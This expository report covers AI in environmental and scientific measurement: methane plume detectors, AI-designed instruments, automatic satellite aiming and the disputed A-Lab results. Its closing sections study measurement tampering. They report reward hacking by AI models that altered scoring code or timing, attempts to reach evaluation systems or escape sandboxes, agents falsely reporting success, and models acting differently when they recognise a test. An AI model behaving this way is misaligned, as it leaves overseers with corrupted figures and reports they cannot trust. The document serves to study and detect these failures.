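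On real images, MAPL-EMIT found 84 per cent of the 1,689 plumes in a catalogue that NASA scientists had checked by hand. Analysts made the catalogue from matched-filter images, so it may omit the same faint plumes as other human labels. The model also reported many plumes that were not in the catalogue. Some are probably leaks that the analysts missed or left out as uncertain, and others are false alarms. To estimate how many were false, the team ran the model on 20,000 scenes where they expected few plumes and got 1,513 detections. A separate comparison with methane's spectrum supported 355 of them. The other 1,158 amount to about one unconfirmed detection in every 17 scenes, which the team treats as a conservative estimate of the false alarm rate. However, the comparison uses the same image as the model, so a mineral with a spectrum very similar to methane's could cause errors in both.

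Some of the other tests are more independent. The model received no wind data, yet the plumes it drew over landfills usually pointed downwind. It also found five of seven controlled releases. This shows that it can find real gas, but with so few releases, its true detection rate for similar leaks could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent.

### Choosing between sources of labels

The source of the labels determines who or what can mislead the model.

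| Source of labels | Example | Fitted to the measured party's figures? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | ReGNL, if used to check the same governments | Yes | Reproduces exaggeration |
| Another satellite | Night lights of Chiovelli and colleagues | No | Inherits the older instrument's faults |
| Analysts' outlines | IMEO's detectors | No | Omits plumes that analysts cannot find |
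| Simulated plumes | MAPL-EMIT | No | Depends on the realism of the simulation |
| Controlled releases | Used here only for testing | No | Few examples in few places |
| Direct metering | Chimneys with emission monitors | Only if the measured party runs the meters | Covers only sites with meters |

Controlled releases provide the most trustworthy labels, but each one requires a crew, a supply of gas and a satellite pass. Seven or twenty releases are enough to test a model with millions of parameters but too few to train it. Training on simulated plumes and testing on metered releases is therefore sensible, provided the developers don't keep adjusting the model until it passes the same few releases.

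Direct metering can produce many more training labels. Suppose a country has reliable monitors in 500 power station chimneys. Researchers could train a model to estimate emissions from satellite images of those plants, then apply it to a country without monitors. Because the model wouldn't use the second government's reports, researchers could use its estimates to check them. The estimates would be too low if the second country's plants burned dirtier coal that looked the same from above. And if the plants in the first country ran their own monitors, the labels would be self-reported figures again. Training on readings from the company that used water barrels and nitrogen to lower its sulphur dioxide figures would have led the model to underestimate emissions.

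### What learned models add

The strongest argument for learned models is that they let a few analysts monitor many sites. IMEO's system for Sentinel-2 and Landsat processes about 50,000 images a month from more than 3,800 sites. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate that analysts would have to review 22 times as many images to find 500 plumes without it, and that five analysts can do work with it that would otherwise need dozens. In the 26 months to February 2026, its detections led to 2,776 notifications in 25 countries.

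Some of those notifications had results. A gas disposal facility at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria had been leaking since at least 1999, and by 2024 it was losing an estimated 27,500 tonnes of methane a year. The emissions stopped in October 2024, and the Algerian authorities and the operator confirmed they had acted on the notifications. In Libya, the detector found an unlisted leak, which the operator traced to tanks of drilling mud. An inventory based on a list of known equipment could easily have missed it.

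Learned models can also find leaks that careful analysts miss or leave out. NASA's catalogue had potential plumes at 17 of the world's 25 highest-emitting landfills, and MAPL-EMIT found them at 24. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the catalogue deliberately includes only plumes its analysts are highly confident about. IMEO's hyperspectral detector, however, missed slightly more plumes than a simple threshold did. A learned model may therefore miss more or fewer plumes than the method it replaces, depending on how many false alarms its users will accept.

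A model also has the advantage of applying one rule to every site. Analysts draw the edges of a plume differently, which affects the estimated leak rate, so Růžička and colleagues regard manual outlining as subjective and inconsistent. A fixed model's output does not change because a company is a large donor or a national champion. However, the chance of detection still varies by site. MARS-S2L works best over bright, uniform desert, such as Algeria's. In Venezuela, where the ground is darker and the images noisier, it detects only the largest plumes, so a company there is much less likely to receive a notification than one in Algeria with an identical leak.

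### When many checkers make the same mistake

Several checkers can reach the same wrong answer if they rely on the same model. Suppose n groups estimate one leak, each with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two groups have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

If ten groups each have an error of 30 per cent and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically wrong by 9.5 per cent. A correlation of 0.8 between the errors raises that to about 27 per cent, and it would still be about 27 per cent with a hundred groups.

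Růžička and colleagues averaged the output of five neural networks to reduce false alarms in plume detection, and their results also illustrate shared errors. The networks had the same design and training data but different random starting points. On the 200 test scenes, a single network raised an average of 3,565 false alarms, and the group of five raised 1,501. Many of the false alarms differed from one network to the next, so averaging removed them. But averaging did not reduce the number of missed plumes, which was 104 for the group and an average of 98 for a single network, because it could do little about plumes that all five tended to miss.

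Reusing a model across instruments can link their errors in the same way. Networks trained on EMIT images found an average of 103 of the 137 plumes in test scenes from the German satellite EnMAP, for which the team had few labelled plumes. Networks trained on EnMAP images alone found 70. Reuse is therefore the better choice for finding leaks. But if EMIT and EnMAP both show a plume over the same hillside, the second detection is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the same network may have mistaken the same rock for gas twice.

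Public data and models spread these links between organisations. IMEO has published its labelled images and its models, and a separate dataset, *MethaneSET-S2*, repackages about 87,000 of its image pairs. Google's researchers have also released MAPL-EMIT and its simulated plumes (Batchu and Conserva, 2026, *Mapping global methane emissions from space with deep learning*). Openness lets outsiders find faults and gives small teams tools they could not build themselves. But a university, a consultancy and a regulator may each train their own detector and still share the blind spots of the same seven analysts.

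IMEO frequently retrains its detector on all the data it has, including detections that its analysts have confirmed. If analysts looked only at what the detector flagged, a type of plume that it missed would never be labeled, and later versions would keep missing it. Analysts do look beyond what it flags. In March 2025, for example, they recorded a weak plume at a site in Argentina that the model had not detected. But the detector is meant to reduce the number of images that people look at, so the more they rely on it, the fewer of its misses they are likely to catch.

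A shared model matters most when the checker and the measured party both use it. Suppose a gas company surveys its own wells with a public detector and reports the 60 tonnes an hour it finds. A regulator runs the same detector on images from another satellite and also finds 60. If the wells really emit 100 tonnes, and the other 40 come from a kind of leak the detector misses, the two figures will agree although neither side has cheated.

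## AI systems that design, aim and operate instruments

The plume detectors interpret images from satellites that people designed and pointed. AI systems can also design and point instruments, and in some laboratories one system makes a sample, measures it and interprets the result. Outsiders have fewer chances to notice a mistake when a single system does more of these jobs.

### Designing an instrument from a stated objective

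Gravitational waves are ripples in space that come from events such as the merging of two black holes. A detector splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two long arms at right angles, and recombines them after they return from mirrors at the far ends. A passing wave stretches one arm relative to the other, which changes the brightness of the recombined light. The arms of the American LIGO observatory are 4 kilometres long, and a wave may change an arm's length by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Ground vibrations, heat in the mirrors and fluctuations in the laser light can all hide this change, so designers spend much of their effort on reducing noise.

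A search algorithm needs a simulator that predicts the noise of any proposed layout, and an objective that turns the prediction into one number. In simplified form, it minimises

C(θ) = Σ log S(f; θ) + penalties,

where θ is a list of design choices such as mirror positions and laser power, S is the predicted noise at frequency f, and the sum runs over the frequencies of interest. The penalties rise when a layout breaks a practical limit, for example by putting too much light on a mirror. The algorithm calculates how C would respond to a small change in each choice, moves all of them in the direction that lowers C, and repeats this many times. It can get stuck at a layout that no small change improves, so engineers start it from many random layouts and keep the best result.

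Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used AI to explore possible detector layouts. They published more than 50 that, in simulations, outperform the current plans for the next generation of detectors under realistic experimental constraints. Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, designed a network of fictional L-shaped detectors in two steps. They first set the length and orientation of the arms by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries options and receives a score for each. They then tuned the inside of the detectors with a simulation written so that the computer could directly calculate the effect of small changes. They think the approach could help real projects, given precise data and detailed, realistic simulations.

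The simulator's accuracy matters because a search tends to favor designs whose performance the simulator overestimates. More laser power reduces one kind of noise but also heats the mirrors and distorts them. If the simulator left out the heating, the algorithm would raise the power to the highest permitted value, and the finished detector would perform worse than predicted.

Manufacturing errors cause a similar problem. Layout A might have a noise of 1.0 if built exactly as drawn and 3.0 if a mirror is slightly out of place, while layout B has 1.2 and 1.3. A search that scores only the exact drawings will choose A, although B is the better instrument to build. Scoring each layout on 20 sets of random errors would fix this, but a search that took 10,000 simulations would then take 200,000. At a minute each, that is 139 days instead of 7. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations*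 (2025) explores neural networks as simulators, which could make such searches practical. The search could then choose layouts that the network wrongly scores well, so engineers would have to recheck the winning layouts with the full simulation.

### Trusting an instrument that nobody fully understands

Calibration against known inputs can succeed even if nobody knows why the instrument works. People used mercury thermometers for more than a century before physicists had a correct theory of heat. Physicists can calibrate a gravitational-wave detector by pushing a mirror with a second laser of known power and recording the response, whether a person or an algorithm chose the detector's layout. An AI-designed instrument can therefore have fully independent calibration.

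Understanding how an instrument works helps people decide what to test. Suppose an algorithm designs a methane sensor, and a crew finds that it reads metered releases correctly on 30 dry days. If the sensor also responds to water vapour, it might report 50 kilograms an hour too much on a humid coast. An engineer who knew the sensor used a wavelength that water also absorbs would have tested it in humid air. Without that knowledge, the crew can test in randomly chosen conditions, but this reduces the risk without removing it. A sensor that fails in 10 per cent of conditions would still pass 30 random tests about 4 per cent of the time.

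An instrument that people do not understand can be trustworthy in the conditions in which they have tested it, but much less so outside them. A second instrument of a different design gives further protection, unless the same search and the same simulator produced both. The gravitational-wave designs are a fairly easy case because they consist of lasers and mirrors whose physics is well known, so people can analyse them part by part, unlike a neural network. Krenn and his co-authors could explain the layouts that had at first looked unorthodox.

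The objective can also reflect the interests of whoever writes it. A carmaker could ask a search algorithm for the cheapest fuel meter that is accurate to within 5 per cent on the official test cycle. That objective does not reward accuracy on a motorway, so the meter might pass the test and under-report fuel use elsewhere, even though no engineer had designed a defeat device. A regulator could reduce this risk by calibrating the meter in conditions that the objective did not cover.

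### Aiming a satellite automatically

A satellite with a narrow field of view can photograph only a small part of the ground beneath it, so in dynamic targeting it decides where to point while in flight. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the satellite looks ahead along its path, an on-board computer searches the image for clouds or unusual heat, and the satellite points its main sensor at the best target as it passes overhead. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports that CogniSAT-6 had demonstrated cloud avoidance this way in orbit by July 2025. It also reports much more useful measurements of volcanic plumes when a good classifier chooses the targets.

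*Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) describes the usual goal as sampling as many high-value targets as possible with the energy available. Many existing methods are "greedy", meaning they always take the observation with the highest immediate reward. Choosing targets this way is sensible for finding leaks that need repair, but it gives badly wrong totals if analysts treat the chosen sites as typical.

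In a hypothetical region with 100 gas sites, 10 sites emit 100 kilograms an hour each and 90 emit 10, for a true total of 1,900 kilograms an hour. The satellite can observe 20 of them and measures each one perfectly. An analyst multiplies the average reading by 100 to estimate the total.

| How the satellite chooses its 20 sites | Large sites observed | Small sites observed | Average reading (kg/h) | Estimated total (kg/h) |
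|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average result) | 2 | 18 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Largest first, then at random | 10 | 10 | 55 | 5,500 |

The second estimate is almost three times too high, although every reading is correct. Calibrating the sensor again would not help. The analyst can correct the estimate by dividing each reading by the probability that the satellite would choose that site:

total = Σ (xᵢ / πᵢ),

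where xᵢ is a reading and πᵢ the probability. The large sites were certain to be chosen, so they contribute 10 × 100 = 1,000. Each small site had a 1 in 9 chance, so the ten that the satellite observed contribute 10 × 10 × 9 = 900, and the total is 1,900. This works only if the satellite records how it chose its targets and every site had some chance of selection. With 10 observations instead of 20, the satellite would visit only the large sites, and no correction could recover the other 900 kilograms from its data.

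Avoiding clouds can make a satellite's estimate of total emissions too low. If a country has 50 sites in a dry north that emit 10 kilograms an hour each, and 50 in a cloudy south that emit 30, the true total is 2,000. A satellite that takes 18 of its 20 readings in the north will find an average of 12, which implies a total of 1,200. Analysts could estimate each half separately and get 2,000, but the figure for the south would be based on two readings.

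The on-board computer could also decide which images to send to the ground, since a satellite can transmit only a limited amount of data. Say the satellite takes 1,000 images, 50 of which contain a plume, and transmits the 100 that the computer rates most promising, including 40 of those with plumes. Analysts on the ground would have no record of the other ten. They could ask for a random sample of the 900 rejected images, but a sample of 45 would most likely contain no plume. They would need half of the rejected images to find about five of the missing plumes, which would defeat much of the purpose of filtering.

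Automatic aiming can also make observation more predictable. If companies know that unusual heat attracts the sensor, they have another reason to enclose their flares. Automatic aiming can repeat errors in companies' inventories as well, because a satellite that takes its targets from those inventories will never be aimed at the sites they omit, such as the leaking mud tanks in Libya. Reserving some observations for places chosen at random would reduce both problems, though some passes would be wasted on empty ground.

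### A laboratory that checks its own products

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The researchers took the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials, and checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Learned models proposed recipes based on published ones. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction.

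A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing d between its layers of atoms:

n · λ = 2d · sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, θ the angle and n a whole number. A powder therefore produces a pattern of peaks. To identify what is in it, software calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture would give and adjusts the mixture's details until the two patterns match as closely as possible, a process called Rietveld refinement. At the A-Lab, learned models proposed the mixture and another program carried out the refinement. If the target made up no more than half of the product, the laboratory tried another recipe.

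The A-Lab's count of successes was thus self-reported. The X-ray pattern was a physical measurement, but the laboratory that made the sample also interpreted the pattern.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 products they counted as claimed successes, 35 had at least one of four errors. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted very badly, often missing strong peaks. In 8 the refinement used a different structure from the one predicted, and 3 compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals. The most common error, in 24 cases, concerned the order of the atoms.

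The computed structures give each element its own positions, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. An ordered version might therefore be new even though chemists have known the disordered one for decades. One A-Lab target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost identically, and the ordered and disordered versions are nearly impossible to tell apart by X-ray diffraction. Leeman and colleagues successfully fitted the pattern with a disordered compound from the 1980s plus some tin oxide.

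Sometimes the X-rays could distinguish an ordered structure from an ordinary mixture. For a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the ordered structure should produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, and the measured pattern had none. The spacing between the atoms also matched an ordinary mixture. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's structure. If the width changes in proportion to the share of nickel, that share is (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172), or about 26 per cent, close to the 25 per cent in the recipe.

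The critics did not have the original data files, so they reconstructed the patterns from the published graphs. This lowered the quality of the patterns, and the critics did not claim that their own fits were definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab, had already answered early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he posted additional data which he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

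In their January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had refined the patterns again by hand, and reviewers had assessed the results. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

| | Original article, 2023 | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Corrected article, 2026 |
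|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Result | 41 made (71%) | Errors in 35 of 36 claimed successes | 36 made (63%), 4 inconclusive |
| Novelty | New materials | None new | New to the platform |

The 36 compounds in the last column are not the same 36 that the critics examined, which included two that needed human help. The corrected article, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues counted many of the same products as known materials. Both descriptions can be correct for the same powder, but the researchers largely concede the critics' point on novelty in the correction. The article's supplement now lists earlier reports of related materials for all but 4 of the 42 compounds not listed as failures, although one of those reports appeared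 after the researchers submitted their paper.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the compounds were correctly identified. The corrected article states that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included, whereas the critics found many of the original fits too poor to support any conclusion. The peer-reviewed reanalysis deserves more weight than the laboratory's first reading, but it was done by the original team using the same X-ray patterns. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, recommends that future projects confirm such results with independent tests of a different kind. One option is to measure which elements are present, although in a mixed powder this gives only an average over all the compounds.

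### Why the laboratory's own reading was a weak check

The A-Lab's errors were linked because its targets and the check on them relied on the same computed structures, in which the atoms were perfectly ordered. The model used to identify the targets was trained on diffraction patterns simulated from those structures, so the check also left out any disorder missing from the database. A chemist who first compared each pattern with known compounds would have had a better chance of noticing the errors.

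The team had also tested the refinement program on known inputs, but only a few. According to the supplement, they trained it on eight patterns from samples of one lithium compound and tested it on three mixtures of two others in known proportions. It recovered the proportions reasonably well. The laboratory then used it on targets that spanned 33 elements, so the test, though fair, covered little of its later work.

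Stopping at the first good reading adds a further bias. Suppose a target really makes up 30 per cent of the product whatever the recipe, and the laboratory's reading has a standard error of 15 percentage points. A single reading will exceed 50 per cent about 9 per cent of the time. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target, and the chance that at least one of six readings exceeds 50 per cent is 44 per cent. Some reported successes will therefore be only noise. Measuring the winning sample again would remove most of them, because a second reading would pass only 9 per cent of the time. It would not remove an error that every reading shares, such as failing to consider a disordered structure.

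### Later results from robotic laboratories

More modest claims from robotic laboratories are easier to believe. The US Department of Energy's *New Approach to Materials Synthesis* (2025) reports that a new way of choosing starting ingredients gave purer products for 32 of 35 target materials. Because this result compares recipes, the difference in purity is still correct if the software overestimates both products by 10 percentage points. The result would be wrong only if the software's errors favoured one set of ingredients.

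The A-Lab is still running. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) used it to study when pairs of powders begin to react, a question that does not depend on whether any product is new. The laboratory made 1,035 samples. The robots failed to recover 26, and the researchers excluded another 9 because the refinement was poor, leaving 1,000 to analyse. Because the researchers reported these losses, a reader can work out how much they could affect a result. For example, if half of the 1,000 samples had reacted, the share among all 1,035 would be between 48 and 52 per cent, whatever happened in the missing 35.

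*Dara* (2025), which cites the critique of the A-Lab, presents software that tests several hypotheses about which compounds are in a powder. This answers one of the critics' main objections, that the A-Lab's analysis looked only for evidence that the target was present.

### Ordinary error and a stake in the result

The A-Lab's supplement reports problems in about 3.9 per cent of operations over 2,455 samples, mostly mechanical ones such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5 per cent of the samples. A fault of this kind pauses the task until a person deals with it. A misidentified compound is much harder to notice, because it is recorded as a success and the work continues.

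These errors can occur even when the operator gains nothing from the result. The refinement program was rewarded for improving the match between the measured and calculated patterns, whether or not the powder contained the target. The program that chose recipes searched for high readings of the target, but it could raise them only by changing the chemistry. The researchers had an interest in an impressive number, as researchers usually do, but technical causes are enough to explain the errors.

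If one program instead did both jobs and received a reward for every target it reported as made, it could increase its reward by finding better recipes. It could also deliberately distort the reading by leaving rival compounds out of the refinement, so that their peaks were attributed to the target. The published record might look the same in either case.

The pattern of errors can help separate a technical fault from the effect of a reward. The critics examined only products that the A-Lab had claimed as at least partial successes, and the correction covers only how many of 40 successes survived, so neither shows whether the laboratory also overlooked compounds it had made. A fairer test would give it 100 powders of known composition, half of them containing the target, and count both missed and false targets. Ten of each would suggest ordinary error. One missed and nineteen false would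 show a bias towards reporting success, which could still have a technical cause such as the missing disordered structures. The testers could then retrain the program with a larger reward for each reported success and repeat the test. The bias should grow if it comes from the reward and stay about the same if its cause is purely technical.

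## Whether an AI system could corrupt the measurement of its own results

A robotic laboratory that misread more samples as successes when its reward grew would be close to measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the readings look good without bringing about the result that people wanted. The argument that a system could do this undetected has four premises:

1. Developers optimise the system on a measured figure.
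2. The system can influence the sensor, the data or the model that interprets them.
3. Improving the reading is sometimes easier than improving the result.
4. No channel outside the system's influence shows the difference.

If all four are true, the reported figure can keep improving while the actual result stays the same or gets worse. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first three much better than the fourth.

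### Where the argument comes from

An early version of this concern appears in *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting "what we can measure", and thought this could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, a police force might use an AI system to reduce reported crime, and the system might discourage victims from reporting because that works faster than catching burglars. In his second scenario, training produces patterns that expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. The police example does not require a system that expands its own influence, but it is unclear why people would keep using the system once burglary victims had told each other that they were discouraged from reporting.

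*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical system in which a model predicts what cameras will record after each possible action, and a planner picks the actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model would have to take the tampering into account to predict the recording correctly, so it would contain information that people could not see in the recording.

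Training a model to report what it knows about the real situation is difficult. Suppose a camera records a diamond in a vault, and people reward the model when it correctly says whether the diamond is there. They can mark only the answers they can check from the recording. A model that reports whether the diamond is really there will get full marks, but so will one that reports what a person watching the recording would believe. Their answers differ only when something has tampered with the camera, and then nobody can supply the right answer.

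The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe a case that would defeat every training method it had thought of, but that such cases "may or may not come up in practice". *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) made part of the problem testable on existing models. Its proposed future work included training a system to act and measuring success more directly.

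### Learning from a measured figure

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by unintended means. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports many examples from its own tests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The models received no reward for their scores in those tests, but METR suggests they had learned to cheat in training, on tasks that were probably similar. If so, a system could tamper with a gas field's readings even if its owner never rewarded it for low ones.

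Developers could reward a system based on a person's judgement of its work instead of an automatic score. METR expects the same problem to return in another form, because the system can learn to convince the judge.

A figure can also differ from the result without any tampering. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Automatic tests check only some of what maintainers care about, so a change can pass unaltered tests and still be rejected.

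### Access to the clock and the scoring code

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and claimed that they ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Running time is a physical quantity, and the clock worked correctly, but outsiders who ran the code soon disputed the claim. One found that it made training three times slower, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the fault to a subtle error in the code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*.

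Sakana apologised, and in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it said the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* cites a Nikkei Asia report in which Ha put the real gains closer to 10 to 100 per cent, or 1.1 to 2 times.

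Lange, Sun and colleagues tested their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark, in Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times once they excluded the tasks with exploitable faults. If a fifth of the tasks were faulty and the average was a simple one, the faulty tasks must have had an average speed-up of almost 10, so a few false readings can dominate an average. *Kevin* (2025), on a model that another team trained on the same benchmark, also describes reward hacking as prevalent.

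Sakana's system repeatedly generated programs and built on the fastest ones. Such a search will favour programs that benefit from timing errors, even if nothing in the system represents the idea of cheating, just as a search for detector designs favours those that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. NIST, the American standards agency, argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on the model's intent.

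METR's examples are harder to explain as a blind search, because the model, OpenAI's o3, described its plans. When asked to write a fast kernel, it returned an answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and it interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to take almost no time. In other tasks it altered the scoring code to give itself full marks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. This may be because the model could see the entire scoring function in the research tasks.

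The obvious safeguard is to keep the scoring code out of the AI system's reach, as a satellite is out of a gas company's reach, but people can misjudge what the system can reach. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a cybersecurity test that nobody could solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. One model ran code on an outside internet service and used it to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered an alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked on less secure infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

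### When the reading is easier to improve than the result

A system that weighed costs would tamper whenever

t + d · P < r,

where t is the effort of tampering, d the chance of detection, P the penalty, and r the effort of achieving the real result. If a repair costs 100 units, changing a reading costs 5 and the penalty is 200, the chance of detection has to exceed 47.5 per cent to make the repair the better choice. If somebody locks up the sensor so well that tampering costs 150, the repair is better even with no chance of detection. The premise is therefore false for some instruments. Changing a file is usually cheap, while changing the air above a gas field without fixing the leak is often expensive.

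Current models may not weigh drawbacks like this at all. After o3 had produced its plan for the fast kernel, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also added instructions to a different task, in which the model had to speed up a training program, and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces part of the results. The model planned to cheat in 16 runs with the original instructions and in 19 when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. The difference could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly did not solve the problem. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real-world consequences, the model planned to cheat in 14 runs, though METR thought the scenario still looked contrived.

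*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an independent repeat in which an AI judge found cheating in all ten runs, and suggests that the model simply misunderstood the task. The ten "no" answers are evidence against this for the fast kernel, but not necessarily for other tasks, since o3 reliably thought its actions were legitimate on some of them. People paid to do METR's tasks rarely cheated in the same way. METR knows of one case, and of a few people who started their clocks late.

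The tendency to cheat differs greatly between models, which suggests that training can reduce it. Anthropic's Siren test gives a model an ordinary task in a virtual environment with a deliberately weak boundary and leaves a file of passwords outside it. According to a Russian report, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to get out in 25.8 per cent of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent. After additional training, newer models tried in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, and a written reminder of the rule also sharply reduced attempts. These are a developer's figures for its own models, and they measure attempts to escape a boundary, not tampering with a score.

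Cheating rates also depend on the test. On a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11 per cent, and Grok the highest, 78 per cent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on another benchmark, which is still in progress. Neither benchmark measures how often it would cheat at a real job. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. In one, the agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the whole set.

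### Channels that show the difference

Outsiders refuted Sakana's claim within days because anyone with a suitable processor could rerun the code. They timed it with their own clocks, which Sakana's evaluation code could not affect.

Some false timings can be detected without an independent clock because a processor's maximum speed limits how quickly a program can run. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. This takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the processor can do at most 990 trillion a second, so any reading below 0.138 milliseconds is false. The limit comes from the processor's specifications, which the AI system did not write. But the check misses false readings above that limit. If a program actually took 0.6 milliseconds, a false reading of 0.2 milliseconds would triple its apparent speed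 and still pass. The lab adds that new exploits emerge after it patches the known ones, and that they are often harder to detect.

Asking the model about its own conduct is a much weaker check. AISI ran five models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, when AISI asked the models afterwards, they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better as a check. Claude Opus 4.7 produced none in 87 per cent of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 per cent. Both checks rely on text from the system under investigation, so neither is independent.

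METR's 2025 data allow a rough estimate of how many cases of cheating a search can miss. METR looked for cheating by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two ways. Inspecting unusually high scores turned up three real cases, and having an AI model read the records turned up four. Two cases were in both groups, so METR found five altogether. If the two methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which leaves one undiscovered. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, the true number is higher. The estimate is very uncertain with so few cases, but the same calculation would work on a larger set.

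Undetected or disputed cheating can make a measurement almost useless. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on how METR treated the suspected cheating.

| Treatment of suspected cheating | Time horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
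| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It judged what the model could do from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. METR's report was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve it and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says they changed no conclusions.

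### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort a measurement without touching the instrument, by behaving differently when it recognises a test, as a car with a defeat device does. This is called evaluation awareness. METR compared 19 tests of whether models behave as intended with 36 tests of ability. It found in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell them apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

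peralice placed one sentence at the start of a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the sentence and 53 per cent with it, but Fable 5.2 went from 34 per cent to 7. The work took a couple of days, used one artificial task, and is tentative by its author's own account. In a more ordinary task with a badly designed score, Fable 5.2 did cheat, so its low rate in obvious traps may say more about recognising traps than about honesty.

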